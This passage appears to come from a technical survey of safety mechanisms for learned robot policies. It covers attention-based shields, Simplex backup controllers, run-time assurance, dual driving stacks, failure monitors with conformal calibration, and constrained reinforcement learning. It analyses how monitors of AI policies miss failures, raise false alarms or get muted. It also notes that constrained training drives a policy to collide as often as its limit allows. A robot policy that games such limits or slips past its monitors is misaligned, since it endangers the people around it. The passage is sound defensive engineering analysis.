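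The KNOWS shield uses a separate detector and depth measurements to locate every movable object, then adds up how much attention each has received over the last few images, relative to its size. It treats every object as an obstacle except the one with the highest score. If no object has a clear lead, it treats them all as obstacles. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, and the whole shield takes 49.3 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 steps a second.

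For comparison, the researchers used a shield that gets one obstacle's exact position at the start and never updates it. The table averages collision rates over four groups of tasks.

| | No shield | Position fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles that stand still | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Obstacles that move | 76% | 71% | 27% |

KNOWS clearly outperforms the comparison shield when obstacles move. But KNOWS also tracks objects and the other shield doesn't, so the experiment can't isolate how much of the gain comes from attention. KNOWS guards only the gripper, and Park and colleagues describe their version of the barrier function as a practical margin rather than a formal certificate.

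Reusing the policy's attention also makes the shield somewhat less independent of the policy. Kim and colleagues recommended that a guardrail share no parameters with the policy, but here the policy's parameters determine which object loses its protection. If the policy mistakes someone's fist for the cup it should pick up, its attention will probably be on the fist, so KNOWS will exempt the fist from protection as the gripper moves toward it. A shield that identified the target independently would usually still protect the fist.

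The researchers' own data suggest that a failing policy tends to give the shield worse information, just when the shield matters most. In 80 runs of the longer tasks, they compared the attention on the correct object early in successful and failed runs. Given one run of each kind, the successful one had the higher value 89% of the time. The researchers present this as a useful sign of whether a run will succeed, and expect better policies to improve the shield too.

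Exempting no objects when the policy's attention is unclear is a sensible defence, but it doesn't help when the policy is clearly focused on the wrong object. A safer design would use attention to choose only among objects that an independent detector has already classified as safe to touch. A fist would then stay protected unless the detector also classified it as safe to touch.

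## Handing control to a simpler backup controller

When a backup controller takes over, it computes every command from its own measurements, and the policy's output has no effect until the policy regains control. A shield, by contrast, leaves the policy in charge of the task, even when a correction has moved the arm to a position from which the policy can't continue. A shield that keeps a verified stop ready is a borderline case, because it discards the policy's action entirely when it carries out the stop.

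### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. Its decision module switches between an advanced but unverified controller and a verified one that performs less well but stays within known limits.

Handing control to a simpler backup controller was originally a way to make software updates safe. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory that never adopted an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to its control program had halted production and the line manager did not want another. Redundant computers don't solve this problem. When three computers vote, two running the old version always outvote a third running the new one. Installing the new version on two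 computers lets its bugs through, because those two then outvote the old version.

Simplex lets the two controllers behave differently as long as both meet the same safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare them to an airliner's pressurised cabin and oxygen masks, which both keep passengers alive.

The same approach suits learned policies. If a limit depends only on the decision module and the verified controller, the evidence for that limit remains valid when a company retrains the VLA.

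Sha returned to the idea in a 2001 paper. Its main point, as Foo summarises it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, is that reliability depends on having a simple and reliable core, not on how much the two controllers differ.

### The switching rule

The decision module has to hand over while the robot is still in a state from which the backup can recover. For a robot driving towards a stationary obstacle, the distance left at the handover must be at least

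speed × switching time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A robot moving at 2 m/s that takes 0.2 s to switch to the backup controller and then brakes at 2 m/s² travels 0.4 m before braking starts and 1 m while braking. It must therefore start the switch at least 1.4 m before the obstacle.

| Case | Latest handover |
|---|---|
| Example above | 1.40 m |
| Robot moves at 0.5 metres per second | 0.16 m |
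| Decision module checks only ten times a second | 1.60 m |
| Wet floor halves the deceleration | 2.40 m |

If the floor is wet and the decision module still uses 1.4 m, the robot will hit the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second, even though the switch worked correctly. The rule also limits the robot's speed in small rooms such as kitchens, where few places are 1.4 m from every obstacle.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

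Aviation has a published standard for this design. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21, is mainly for drones with functions that nobody developed to accepted aviation practice, including machine learning. It calls the method run-time assurance and divides the work among four components:

1. The input manager checks incoming data and drops, corrects or marks invalid values.
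2. The safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a threshold, which lies inside the limits the aircraft must never cross.
3. The switch connects exactly one controller to the aircraft at any time.
4. The recovery function, which is the backup, keeps the aircraft within its limits and returns it to normal operation if possible.

In the braking example, the limit is the obstacle and the threshold is 1.4 m. If the obstacle is a person who then walks away, the policy can resume. If it is a wall, the robot may stay where it is, which is also acceptable under the standard.

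The designer has to account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery. The standard also recommends preventing frequent switching, for instance by having the backup take control at 1.4 m and return it only at 1.8 m. It warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor controller. A policy that triggered its backup every few minutes might be safe but would get little done.

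Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the components around the unverified function need the assurance level that function would otherwise have needed. If a robot's protective stop must reach PL d, a backup running as an ordinary program on the policy's computer would not be enough.

The standard's main example is a system on the F-16 fighter that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, steers it clear and returns control to the pilot. The unverified controller is the pilot, who may be disoriented or incapacitated. Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a German study of a cargo drone. If the drone crosses its geofence, the system ends the flight so that the drone doesn't reach a populated area.

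These backups are useful because they work in most situations the aircraft will meet. ASTM defines coverage as the set of states in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can handle it. Designers must not allow the system to operate outside that set.

### Two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software uses a related design in an ordinary car, the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end stack does the core driving, and a conventional stack runs beside it as a guardrail.

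NVIDIA's descriptions of how the car compares the end-to-end model with the conventional stack differ slightly. In The Verge's *Even Nvidia's head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026), Xinzhou Wu, who runs the automotive business, says the conventional stack checks every trajectory from the end-to-end model, at every frame, in the car. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports from a demonstration by Sarah Tariq, a vice president at NVIDIA, that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's.

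Both accounts could be true of the same software, but they imply different guarantees. A check that can veto any unsafe path works like a Simplex decision module, while a choice that weighs safety against comfort does so only if safety always comes first.

NVIDIA hasn't published the rule for this choice, how often the stacks disagree, or how often the check lets a dangerous trajectory through. It also hasn't explained how the check deals with delay. Wu puts the end-to-end model's latency below 100 milliseconds and says a conventional stack usually takes several hundred. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4 m in 300 milliseconds, so the conventional stack may be checking a new trajectory against outdated information about the street.

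The car's awards and certificates don't resolve these questions. Kani reports in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the CLA was Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025 and that DRIVE AV completed a safety assessment by TÜV Rheinland. Euro NCAP rates crash protection and functions such as emergency braking, not the choice between stacks. Kani gives only the result of the TÜV assessment.

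The conventional stack isn't simple in Sha's sense either. NVIDIA calls it a safety-certified perception and planning stack, so it must find other road users and plan a path around them. The company told S&P Global that two diverse algorithms work together to keep decisions safe. By Sha's argument, that diversity matters less than the second stack's own reliability.

For now, the driver is the last backup. In Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026), Mercedes chief executive Ola Källenius calls the software "a very sophisticated level two system". Level 2 is driver assistance, so the driver has to supervise the car and remains responsible. When such a system fails, NVIDIA's design returns control to the driver. At Levels 3 and 4, the car has to reach a low-risk condition by itself.

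Mercedes and NVIDIA plan to use the same pair of stacks in a Level 4 S-Class, according to eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class*. That car will be a better precedent for home robots, whose owners may be in another room when something goes wrong.

### Tesla's case for one network

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defends the second stack by pointing to the limits of testing. In *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*, Hawkins (2026) quotes him as saying of the company's own driving model that "we don't know what it can't do". Tesla, by contrast, relies exclusively on end-to-end networks, according to Hawkins.

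In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, gives the company's reasons for using a single network. Elluswamy argues that engineers can't write human preferences into code very well. For example, most drivers would go around a puddle covering their lane if the oncoming lane were empty, but it is hard to write a formula that weighs a splash against the risk of crossing the line. Separate modules also lose information, particularly about uncertainty, when one passes its result to the next. A single network also has a predictable delay, while the running time of conventional code with many branches can vary unpredictably.

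The talk includes a case where the network did well. When a car ahead spun towards a barrier, the Tesla braked at roughly 4 metres per second squared before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane.

These are good reasons to let a network drive, but weaker reasons to do without a second stack that only checks the network's output, an option Elluswamy doesn't directly discuss. A checker needn't know how early passengers like the car to brake, but its rules must be loose enough to permit good driving. A rule against ever entering the oncoming lane would block the detour around the puddle. Allowing the car to enter only if it can get back before anyone arrives would permit the detour, but the checker would then have to measure oncoming traffic.

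Elluswamy adds that the same network can output a 3D map of obstacles or explain its decisions in words, and that this gives some assurance of safety. These outputs are useful for debugging, but if the network misses a pedestrian, its map may well miss them too.

Waymo also tried pure end-to-end driving and concluded that the approach could not meet its safety standard at the company's scale, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Shirouzu reports for Reuters that Waymo now combines end-to-end AI with rules-based software and maps.

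Public data don't settle the dispute. An NVIDIA executive told Hawkins that drivers took over about as often in NVIDIA's system as in Tesla's when the company tested both. That result is weak evidence about the value of a second stack, which should come mainly from handling failures too rare to appear in such a test. CBT News reports that Tesla's upcoming Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over if the network fails.

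### Pouring boiling water

Slowing down and pulling over is a reasonable response to most problems in a car, but household tasks often have no equivalent. Suppose a robot is pouring boiling water into a cup at 50 millilitres per second when its policy fails. A verified controller can brake the arm, but the kettle stays tilted and the water keeps flowing. If the cup has room for 100 more millilitres, it will overflow after about two seconds.

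A better backup would turn the kettle upright. If switching takes 0.2 seconds, 10 millilitres flow out before the backup acts. If turning the kettle then takes half a second and the flow falls steadily to zero, another 12.5 millilitres flow out. So the switch must start while the cup still has room for about 23 millilitres.

This calculation is the same as the one for braking, but it uses a quantity that is much harder to measure. A scale under the cup could measure it, provided the cup is always on the scale. For any cup on any table, the measurement would probably come from a camera and a neural network.

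Even then, the backup can stop the pour but can't finish it. If someone pulls the cup away at the wrong moment, about a tablespoon and a half of boiling water will land where the cup was, because a handover at that point is too late to prevent the spill.

The table shows how much more a backup has to do as the task goes on.

| Moment | What the backup must do | What it must measure |
|---|---|---|
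| Reaching for the kettle | Brake | Joint angles, distance to people |
| Carrying the kettle | Brake gently and keep it level | The load and its tilt |
| Pouring | Turn the kettle upright | The cup's position and the room left in it |
| Handing over the cup | Hold on or let go | Whether the person has a firm grip |

A backup that could handle every row, for any kettle and any cup, would be nearly as complicated as the policy, and so just as hard to verify. On a humanoid, it would also have to keep the robot from falling.

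Under ASTM's coverage rule, this robot would not be allowed to do any task that includes a moment without a working backup. The alternative is to change the task, for example by having the robot only hold the cup under a water dispenser whose valve the safety controller can close. Closing the valve and braking the arm would then be enough for the pour, but not for handing over a hot cup.

### A decision module that uses the policy's camera

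Steam from the kettle can cloud a camera. If the decision module uses the same images as the policy, both may miss a hand beside the cup, in which case the backup never takes over. Simplex doesn't cover this case, because Sha and colleagues assume the machine's state is observable.

A detector that watches the policy for signs of failure could also trigger the handover, but if it uses the same camera as the policy, it may fail in the same cases. An engineer then can't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both fail, and the same is true of a judge model that fails on the same cases as the policy.

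ASTM requires the backup to use only data that the input manager has checked. Some of these checks are simple, such as rejecting a compass heading above 360 degrees. Others compare independent measurements. If the wheels have moved the robot 30 cm towards a wall and the camera still measures the same 2 m to the wall, the image has probably frozen. These checks won't reveal a hand that never appears in the image, because its absence doesn't conflict with any other measurement. Detecting the hand requires a sensor with different weaknesses from the camera's.

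In NVIDIA's demonstration car, both stacks appear to share their sensors. VideoToBlog's *Navigating San Francisco*, an automated write-up of a company video, lists a single set of cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors, and RoboHorizon reports that everything runs on one chip. The driver provides the independent sensing by watching the road. For Level 4, Wu wants the car to stay safe after any single failure, and the planned hardware has 14 cameras, seven radars and three lidars.

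A robot that pours boiling water unsupervised needs a second kind of sensor for the same reason, and its backup controller should take over whenever the two sensors' readings conflict or either sensor stops sending data. If one sensor is a camera above the kettle, steam would cause the backup to interrupt many harmless pours. The designer can accept these false alarms or pay for a sensor that works through steam, such as radar.

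## Monitors that detect when a policy is failing

A decision module can trigger a backup controller when a measured speed or distance crosses a threshold. But a policy can also fail in ways that no single measurement reveals, such as reaching for the wrong cup or freezing halfway through a pour. A monitor checks for signs of such failures and raises an alarm, but it doesn't compute a corrected action.

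| What the monitor watches | Sign of trouble | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A blocked camera, or a scene unlike the training data | Many unfamiliar scenes are harmless |
| Internal activations | The numbers inside the network resemble those from earlier failures | Needs access to the model and examples of failure |
| Outputs | Jerky, reversing or out-of-range actions | A smooth movement can go to the wrong place |
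| Task progress | The gripper gets no closer to the cup, or drops it | Needs to know the goal and where things are |

NVIDIA's input monitor looks for unfamiliar scenes in images from a building's cameras. Raising an alarm for every unfamiliar scene is too strict for a VLA whose owner can ask for tasks it was not trained on. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested OpenVLA in simulation with altered images. The policy succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with normal images, 17 with a black rectangle over part of the image, and all 100 with changed colours. It is puzzling that the policy failed 43 times with normal images but never with changed colours. Still, a monitor that stopped the robot whenever the colours looked strange would have interrupted 100 successful episodes.

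Most of these monitors predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will hurt someone. Chen and colleagues' robot arm handed a hazardous object to a mannequin baby in 82% of trials. In doing so it completed its task, so a monitor trained on task failure would have had no failure to detect.

### An alarm needs a response that works in time

A monitor that triggers a backup can predict a failure correctly but raise the alarm too late to prevent it. In the kettle example, the backup had to start while the cup still had room for about 23 millilitres, which at full flow is 0.45 seconds before it overflows. An alarm raised 0.2 seconds before the overflow would not prevent the spill.

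Mahato and Ren tried three simple responses to a warning: sending a do-nothing action, repeating the previous action, and ending the run. They point out that none of these diagnoses the scene or recovers the task. If the robot is holding a tilted kettle, all three could leave the water flowing. So engineers have to test the response separately from the monitor.

Some alarms are also late because a monitor that reads the policy's activations gets new ones only when the policy runs. If the robot executes eight actions from each run at 15 actions per second, the policy runs every 533 milliseconds. A glass that slips out of the gripper 75 cm above the floor lands in 390 milliseconds, possibly before the monitor gets new activations.

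### What AUROC measures

Researchers usually compare monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of failed runs a monitor catches against the share of successful runs it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly gets 1.

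Suppose three failed runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The failed run has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. To catch all three failures, the threshold must be just below 0.4. The monitor then also interrupts the successful run that scored 0.7, which is a false alarm in one of every three successful runs.

AUROC also ignores timing. A monitor that notices every dropped glass after it has hit the floor can score a perfect 1.

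### Reading failure from a VLA's features

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that uses a small network to turn the activations in a VLA's last layer into a failure score at each step. The researchers trained the network on successful and failed runs, labelled only by how each run ended, and tested it on tasks that were not in the training data. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per step.

A failure monitor can work across tasks because a model's activations are sometimes similar when it fails at different tasks. When the VLA π0-FAST was failing at simulated household tasks, its activations tended to fall in the same region regardless of the task.

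The simulator ended each run as soon as the robot succeeded, so failed runs were always longer, and a monitor that only counted seconds would have scored perfectly. The researchers avoided this by comparing all runs of a task at the same length. On unseen tasks, the better version of SAFE then averaged an AUROC of 0.78 across four combinations of model and simulator, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

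On a real Franka arm, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a knife on a plate, and held back three tasks for testing. The monitor's AUROC was 0.87 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on the unseen ones. The researchers suspect that failures on the real arm were too varied to produce similar internal representations in the model. A general-purpose robot will usually face unseen tasks, so the more relevant figure is 0.64, which isn't far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

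The timing results are mixed. In two examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. But for π0-FAST in simulation, the monitor predicted 40% of failures after the very first step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the monitor was probably responding to the difficulty of the task or the scene. An alarm that early could be useful because it's safe to call off a task the robot hasn't started.

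### Conformal calibration

A score becomes an alarm only when someone chooses a threshold. Conformal calibration chooses it from successful runs, so that false alarms stay below a set rate. A simple version with a 5% target works like this:

1. Collect 99 successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the highest failure score that the monitor gave at any moment in each run.
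3. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold.
4. During operation, raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds it.

If the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any monitor and any distribution of scores.

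SAFE varies its threshold over the course of a run, because scores can rise even when nothing is wrong. *FailureSpot* (2026), a later monitor that scores each moment separately, sets its threshold in the same way.

Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate takes many successful runs. With 30 runs, even a threshold at the highest recorded score only guarantees a rate of at most one in 31, or 3.2%. A 1% target takes at least 99 runs.

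The guarantee also holds only on average across many possible calibrations. With 99 calibration runs and a 5% target, a particular monitor's actual false alarm rate will usually be between about 2% and 10%.

More importantly, the method doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch failures, because its calibration uses no failed runs. A monitor that outputs random numbers would pass the same calibration, raising false alarms in 5% of successful runs and catching about 5% of failures.

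### When conditions change

The calibration also assumes that new runs resemble the old ones. SAFE calibrated its monitor on familiar tasks and tested it on unseen ones, and on three of the five benchmarks the monitor raised more false alarms than the set rate allowed. None of the alternatives tested kept to the rate on every benchmark.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested SAFE's method on a real arm after changing the objects, tasks, clutter, lighting and starting positions. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With the π0 policy, SAFE's method averaged 0.41 across a range of thresholds, while an alarm that went off in every run would have scored 0.73. A constant alarm gets a high F1 when failures are common, even though it has no practical use, but a monitor that scores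 well below it gives little useful warning.

The proposed remedy is to add runs with distracting objects, changed scenes and reworded instructions to the monitor's training and calibration data. This raised the score with π0 to 0.54, still below the constant alarm's score. With π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the constant alarm's 0.77. The approach is sensible, but it helps most with changes that somebody anticipated.

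### Putting a bound on missed failures

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a monitor that also reads a VLA's activations. The researchers calibrate it for missed failures as well as false alarms. People first marked the moment in each failed run when the policy made an obvious mistake or got stuck. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes by that moment.

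The method then tries many thresholds on both successful and failed runs. It keeps those that pass a statistical test for both targets, for instance at most 10% false alarms and at least 80% of failures caught early. If no threshold passes, the method gives no certificate, and operators know this before the robot is deployed.

They also trained the monitor on activations from before the mistake, because those recorded afterward, such as when a glass has already fallen, reflect a run that has failed rather than one that is about to fail. On unseen tasks, this monitor improved a measure of early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative.

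When conditions matched the calibration, the method met both targets every time it issued a certificate, while other monitors met them 57% to 71% of the time. On unseen tasks, it met the false alarm target in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for the others. This is a large improvement, but the method still missed the target in at least one case in seven, so its guarantee is not reliable on unseen tasks.

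Even a valid bound of this kind is far too weak for a hard constraint. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 hours, a monitor catches 90% of these mistakes in time, and the response always works. That leaves 100 dangerous mistakes per million hours, and PL d allows at most one. To meet PL d, the monitor could miss at most one mistake in 1,000, and showing this with 95% confidence would take a test of about 3,000 dangerous mistakes with no misses.

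### Jerky failures and smooth failures

A monitor that checks only the actions needs no access to the model, so it can work with a policy bought from another company. In the paper that criticised OpenVLA's deployment script, Gupta also tests such a monitor, SafeContract, on three policies in simulation. VQ-BeT is a discrete policy that builds its actions from a fixed set of movement codes. Diffusion Policy is continuous and produces smooth motion. ACT is also continuous but outputs actions in chunks, so its motion can jolt where one chunk meets the next.

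The table shows the AUROC of four signals for predicting that an episode will fail.

| Signal | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the actions reverse direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Number of speed limit violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stalling | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Jerk is a good warning sign of failure for the discrete policy but useless for Diffusion Policy, which can fail while moving smoothly. Frequent reversals of direction predict failure for all three policies, probably because a policy that keeps reversing isn't making progress.

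Gupta's conclusion that engineers should match the monitor to the type of policy seems right, though the evidence is thin. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy pushed a block around a flat surface, while ACT passed a cube between two arms, so the task may explain part of ACT's result. All three are small policies without a pretrained language model, and Gupta didn't test OpenVLA or π0. The signals also cover whole episodes, so an AUROC of 0.93 doesn't show that the reversals came early enough to act on.

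Speed checks don't predict failure, which is why Gupta calls them a blind spot, but a speed limit still caps the force of an impact whether or not the robot finishes its task. A speed monitor that hasn't triggered is not evidence that the policy is doing well.

SafeContract can also keep a running total that rises when actions look unusual compared with the demonstrations. With a 5% setting, each unusual action adds 0.95 and each ordinary one subtracts 0.05, down to zero. If the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 3, four unusual actions in quick succession trigger it, while the effect of a single one disappears after 19 ordinary actions. This prevents many false alarms, but at 15 actions a second, the alarm sounds at least a fifth of a second after the first unusual action.

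### Five needless stops a day

Suppose a robot carries out 500 episodes a day and one in 1,000 fails. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate will stop it needlessly about five times a day. If the monitor catches 80% of failures, only about one alarm in 14 is real. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong will want to raise the threshold or mute the monitor.

Needless stops are also dangerous on a humanoid. At the earlier figure of one fall per 1,000 stops, five false alarms a day would cause a fall about every 200 days.

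Mahato and Ren's results show that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on one layer of OpenVLA's activations to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure. With part of the image covered, its AUROC was 0.972. But the test episodes had the same tasks and starting positions as the training episodes, so the probe may partly have recognised familiar situations. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, without retraining the probe, its AUROC fell to 0.689.

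They then set the alarm threshold using episodes with unaltered images and counted the warnings in those same episodes. The probe raised 3.32 warnings per episode. At 500 episodes a day, that would be 1,660 warnings, or one every 52 seconds around the clock, which is more than anyone could investigate. Some of the warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA often fails even with unaltered images.

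Much of this results from the threshold, which Mahato and Ren set so that 5% of individual steps would exceed it. The reported figures imply episodes of roughly 380 steps, so about 19 steps in each would be above the threshold. Conformal calibration on the highest score in each run would have limited the share of successful episodes with any warning, but it would have raised the threshold and so missed more failures.

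Early warnings can also be misleading. In one test with covered images, the probe's warnings had a lead time of 182 steps, although it had learned to recognise only the last 20 steps before a failure. Many of these warnings were probably false alarms in episodes that happened to fail later.

### Verdicts that go out of date

Some monitors use a vision-language model to check the scene, for example to identify whether the object beside the arm is a box or a person. Each result describes the scene as it was when the camera took the image. If the model receives one image per second and takes half a second to process it, the robot always acts on a result that is between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds old. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers up to 2.4 metres in that time.

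A shield that treats the latest verdict as current will keep a small distance from a "box" that a person has since reached around. If it assumes a person at all times, it may never get past a real box. A compromise is to let the verdict lose weight with age:

p = p<sub>0</sub> + (p<sub>verdict</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) × e<sup>−age/T</sup>

p is the assumed probability that the object is a person, p<sub>verdict</sub> is its value when the verdict is fresh, p<sub>0</sub> is a cautious default, and T sets how fast the verdict fades. Suppose the robot keeps 0.3 m from boxes and 1.0 m from people, and uses p to interpolate between those distances. If a fresh "box" verdict gives a p<sub>verdict</sub> of 10%, p<sub>0</sub> is 70% and T is one second, the zone grows as follows.

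| Age of the "box" verdict | Assumed probability of a person | Distance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10% | 0.37 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 34% | 0.54 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 57% | 0.70 m |
| 5 seconds | 70% | 0.79 m |

The age of a verdict must be measured from when the camera took the image. If the software measures it from when the answer arrives, it treats a 1.5-second-old verdict as one second old and keeps 0.64 m instead of 0.70 m. The formula also lets a "person" verdict fade, which shrinks the zone even though nobody has confirmed that the person left. It would be safer to let only "box" verdicts fade. A crashed model or an unreadable answer must not count as a "box" verdict.

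The wider zone adds little time to react to fast movement. It extends 33 cm further when the verdict is 1.5 seconds old than when it is fresh, and a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second crosses that distance in about 0.2 seconds. A sensor that measures distance directly still has to trigger the stop.

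## Constraints built into the policy itself

Instead of relying on a second model to check the scene, many developers want the policy itself to avoid danger.

The best argument for building constraints into the policy is that its camera images can show whether the robot is holding a knife or a hot pan, or approaching a child, which a safety controller's measurements usually can't. The policy may even represent the necessary information already. *Act on What You See* found that VLAs for navigation represent social signals in a scene, such as where people are, but that imitation training doesn't turn these signals into suitable movement. The paper's method, "teaching VLA policies to act on representations they already possess", cut near-collisions by 86.4%.

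A policy that avoids danger also rarely needs correction. Suppose a shield misses one unsafe action in 1,000. If the policy proposes 200 unsafe actions a day, one gets through about every five days. If it proposes ten, one gets through about every 100 days, provided the shield isn't more likely to miss those ten. The shield also diverts the robot less often into positions from which the policy can't finish its task.

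*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls for "explicitly embedding safety constraints into the VLAs", which it does with constrained reinforcement learning, and describes the result as "safe-by-default behavior".

### Training with a limit on cost

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. The constrained version adds a cost, such as one point per collision, and a limit d on its average:

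maximise J<sub>r</sub> subject to J<sub>c</sub> ≤ d

J<sub>r</sub> is the expected reward per episode and J<sub>c</sub> the expected cost. The usual way to solve this is to maximise J<sub>r</sub> − λ(J<sub>c</sub> − d), where the multiplier λ sets the weight of cost relative to reward. After each round of training, the software raises λ if the measured cost was above d and lowers it if the cost was below d, but never lets λ fall below zero.

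For example, a robot might have two ways to hand over a cup. The fast way succeeds in 95% of episodes and collides in 3%. The slow way succeeds in 90% and collides in 0.5%. With one point per success, the fast way is worth 0.95 − 0.03λ and the slow way 0.90 − 0.005λ, leaving out the term λd, which is the same for both. The slow way is better once λ exceeds 2.

Suppose d is 0.01 and λ changes each round by 50 times the gap between the measured cost and d. While the robot uses the fast way, λ rises by 1 per round. Once it switches to the slow way, λ falls by 0.25 per round until the fast way is the better choice again. The best policy under this limit uses the fast way in one episode out of five, which gives a success rate of 91% and a collision rate of exactly 1%, so training favors a policy that collides as often as the limit allows.

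A policy that runs 500 episodes a day can average five collisions a day and still meet a limit of 0.01 collisions per episode. Because the limit applies only to the average, the policy can meet it even if every collision involves the same person.

Setting d to zero doesn't solve the problem. The software can estimate the cost only from a finite number of episodes, and 3,000 episodes without a collision are still consistent with a rate of one in 1,000. If some collisions remain, λ keeps rising, and the robot may learn to stand still. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that existing methods of this kind often leave some violations or make the policy too cautious. Hu and colleagues, who built the shield AEGIS, call safety in such training "a soft objective".

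### What SafeVLA achieved

Robots can do damage while they learn by trial and error, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) adds that physical trials are expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their policy in simulation, using a collection of 150,000 indoor scenes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The researchers defined five kinds of hazard:

- getting stuck in corners
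- hitting things that had gone out of view
- knocking over fragile items
- making a precariously placed object fall
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

Getting stuck in a corner or touching dangerous equipment added one point to the cost at every step, while each violation of the other three kinds added one point in total. The cost limit was a fifth of what an earlier method, FLaRe, reached when it trained a policy for task success alone. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per run.

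| Training | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43%, cost 13.5 | 86%, cost 10.3 | 14%, cost 14.0 |
| Reward for task success only | 82%, cost 12.4 | 91%, cost 7.1 | 61%, cost 43.4 |
| Same, with safety costs subtracted from the reward | 75%, cost 4.8 | 92%, cost 7.5 | 45%, cost 18.2 |
| Constrained | 87%, cost 1.9 | 93%, cost 0.4 | 64%, cost 8.1 |

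Constrained training cut the total cost across the three tasks by 84% compared with FLaRe, without reducing success. The highest cost in any run was a thirty-fifth of FLaRe's, although a limit on average cost doesn't guarantee a reduction in the worst cases. Home robots will also sometimes be given tasks they can't complete. In tests with such tasks, the constrained policy had an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. It typically explored cautiously for a while and then largely stopped moving.

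For finding an object, the limit works out at about 2.3 points per run. The policy stayed within it in ordinary scenes but exceeded it in all four kinds of altered scene, reaching 2.5 points with different lighting, 3.0 with different materials, 3.1 with different colours and 3.2 with all three changes. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as limited, which is fair next to FLaRe's 12.4, but a hard constraint would have to hold however the scene looked.

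The results also depended heavily on which hazards the training included. A policy trained in single rooms without the special hazards had a cost of 5.0 instead of 1.9 and a success rate of 65% instead of 87%. None of the five hazard categories involves a person, so the results don't show how the policy would behave around a child.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a pick-up task on a real two-armed robot, which they show in videos but without giving counts. Because simulated and real images differ, they used a separate model to convert the camera images into object positions and orientations. This brings back part of the object list that end-to-end policies were supposed to make unnecessary.

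Later work changes how the policy learns about safety costs. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA on future safety costs that a video world model predicts from the VLA's actions. *ShieldVLA* learns a reachability value like the one in latent safety filters, but uses it during training. The policy learns to complete the task where the value indicates safety and to recover near unsafe states. A vision-language model scores the images, so people don't have to label them. Across five benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reduced safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The boundary between safe and unsafe states is still one network's estimate, learned from another network's scores.

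### Collisions with a simulated hand

*LIBERO-Safety* tests how well policies avoid danger after training on safe demonstrations alone. The researchers trained eight VLAs on demonstrations that a motion planner generated and people screened for collisions. They tested the models on 60 simulated tasks, including grasping objects safely, working with a person, and moving around a hand that is holding something. Any violation ended the run and counted as a failure.

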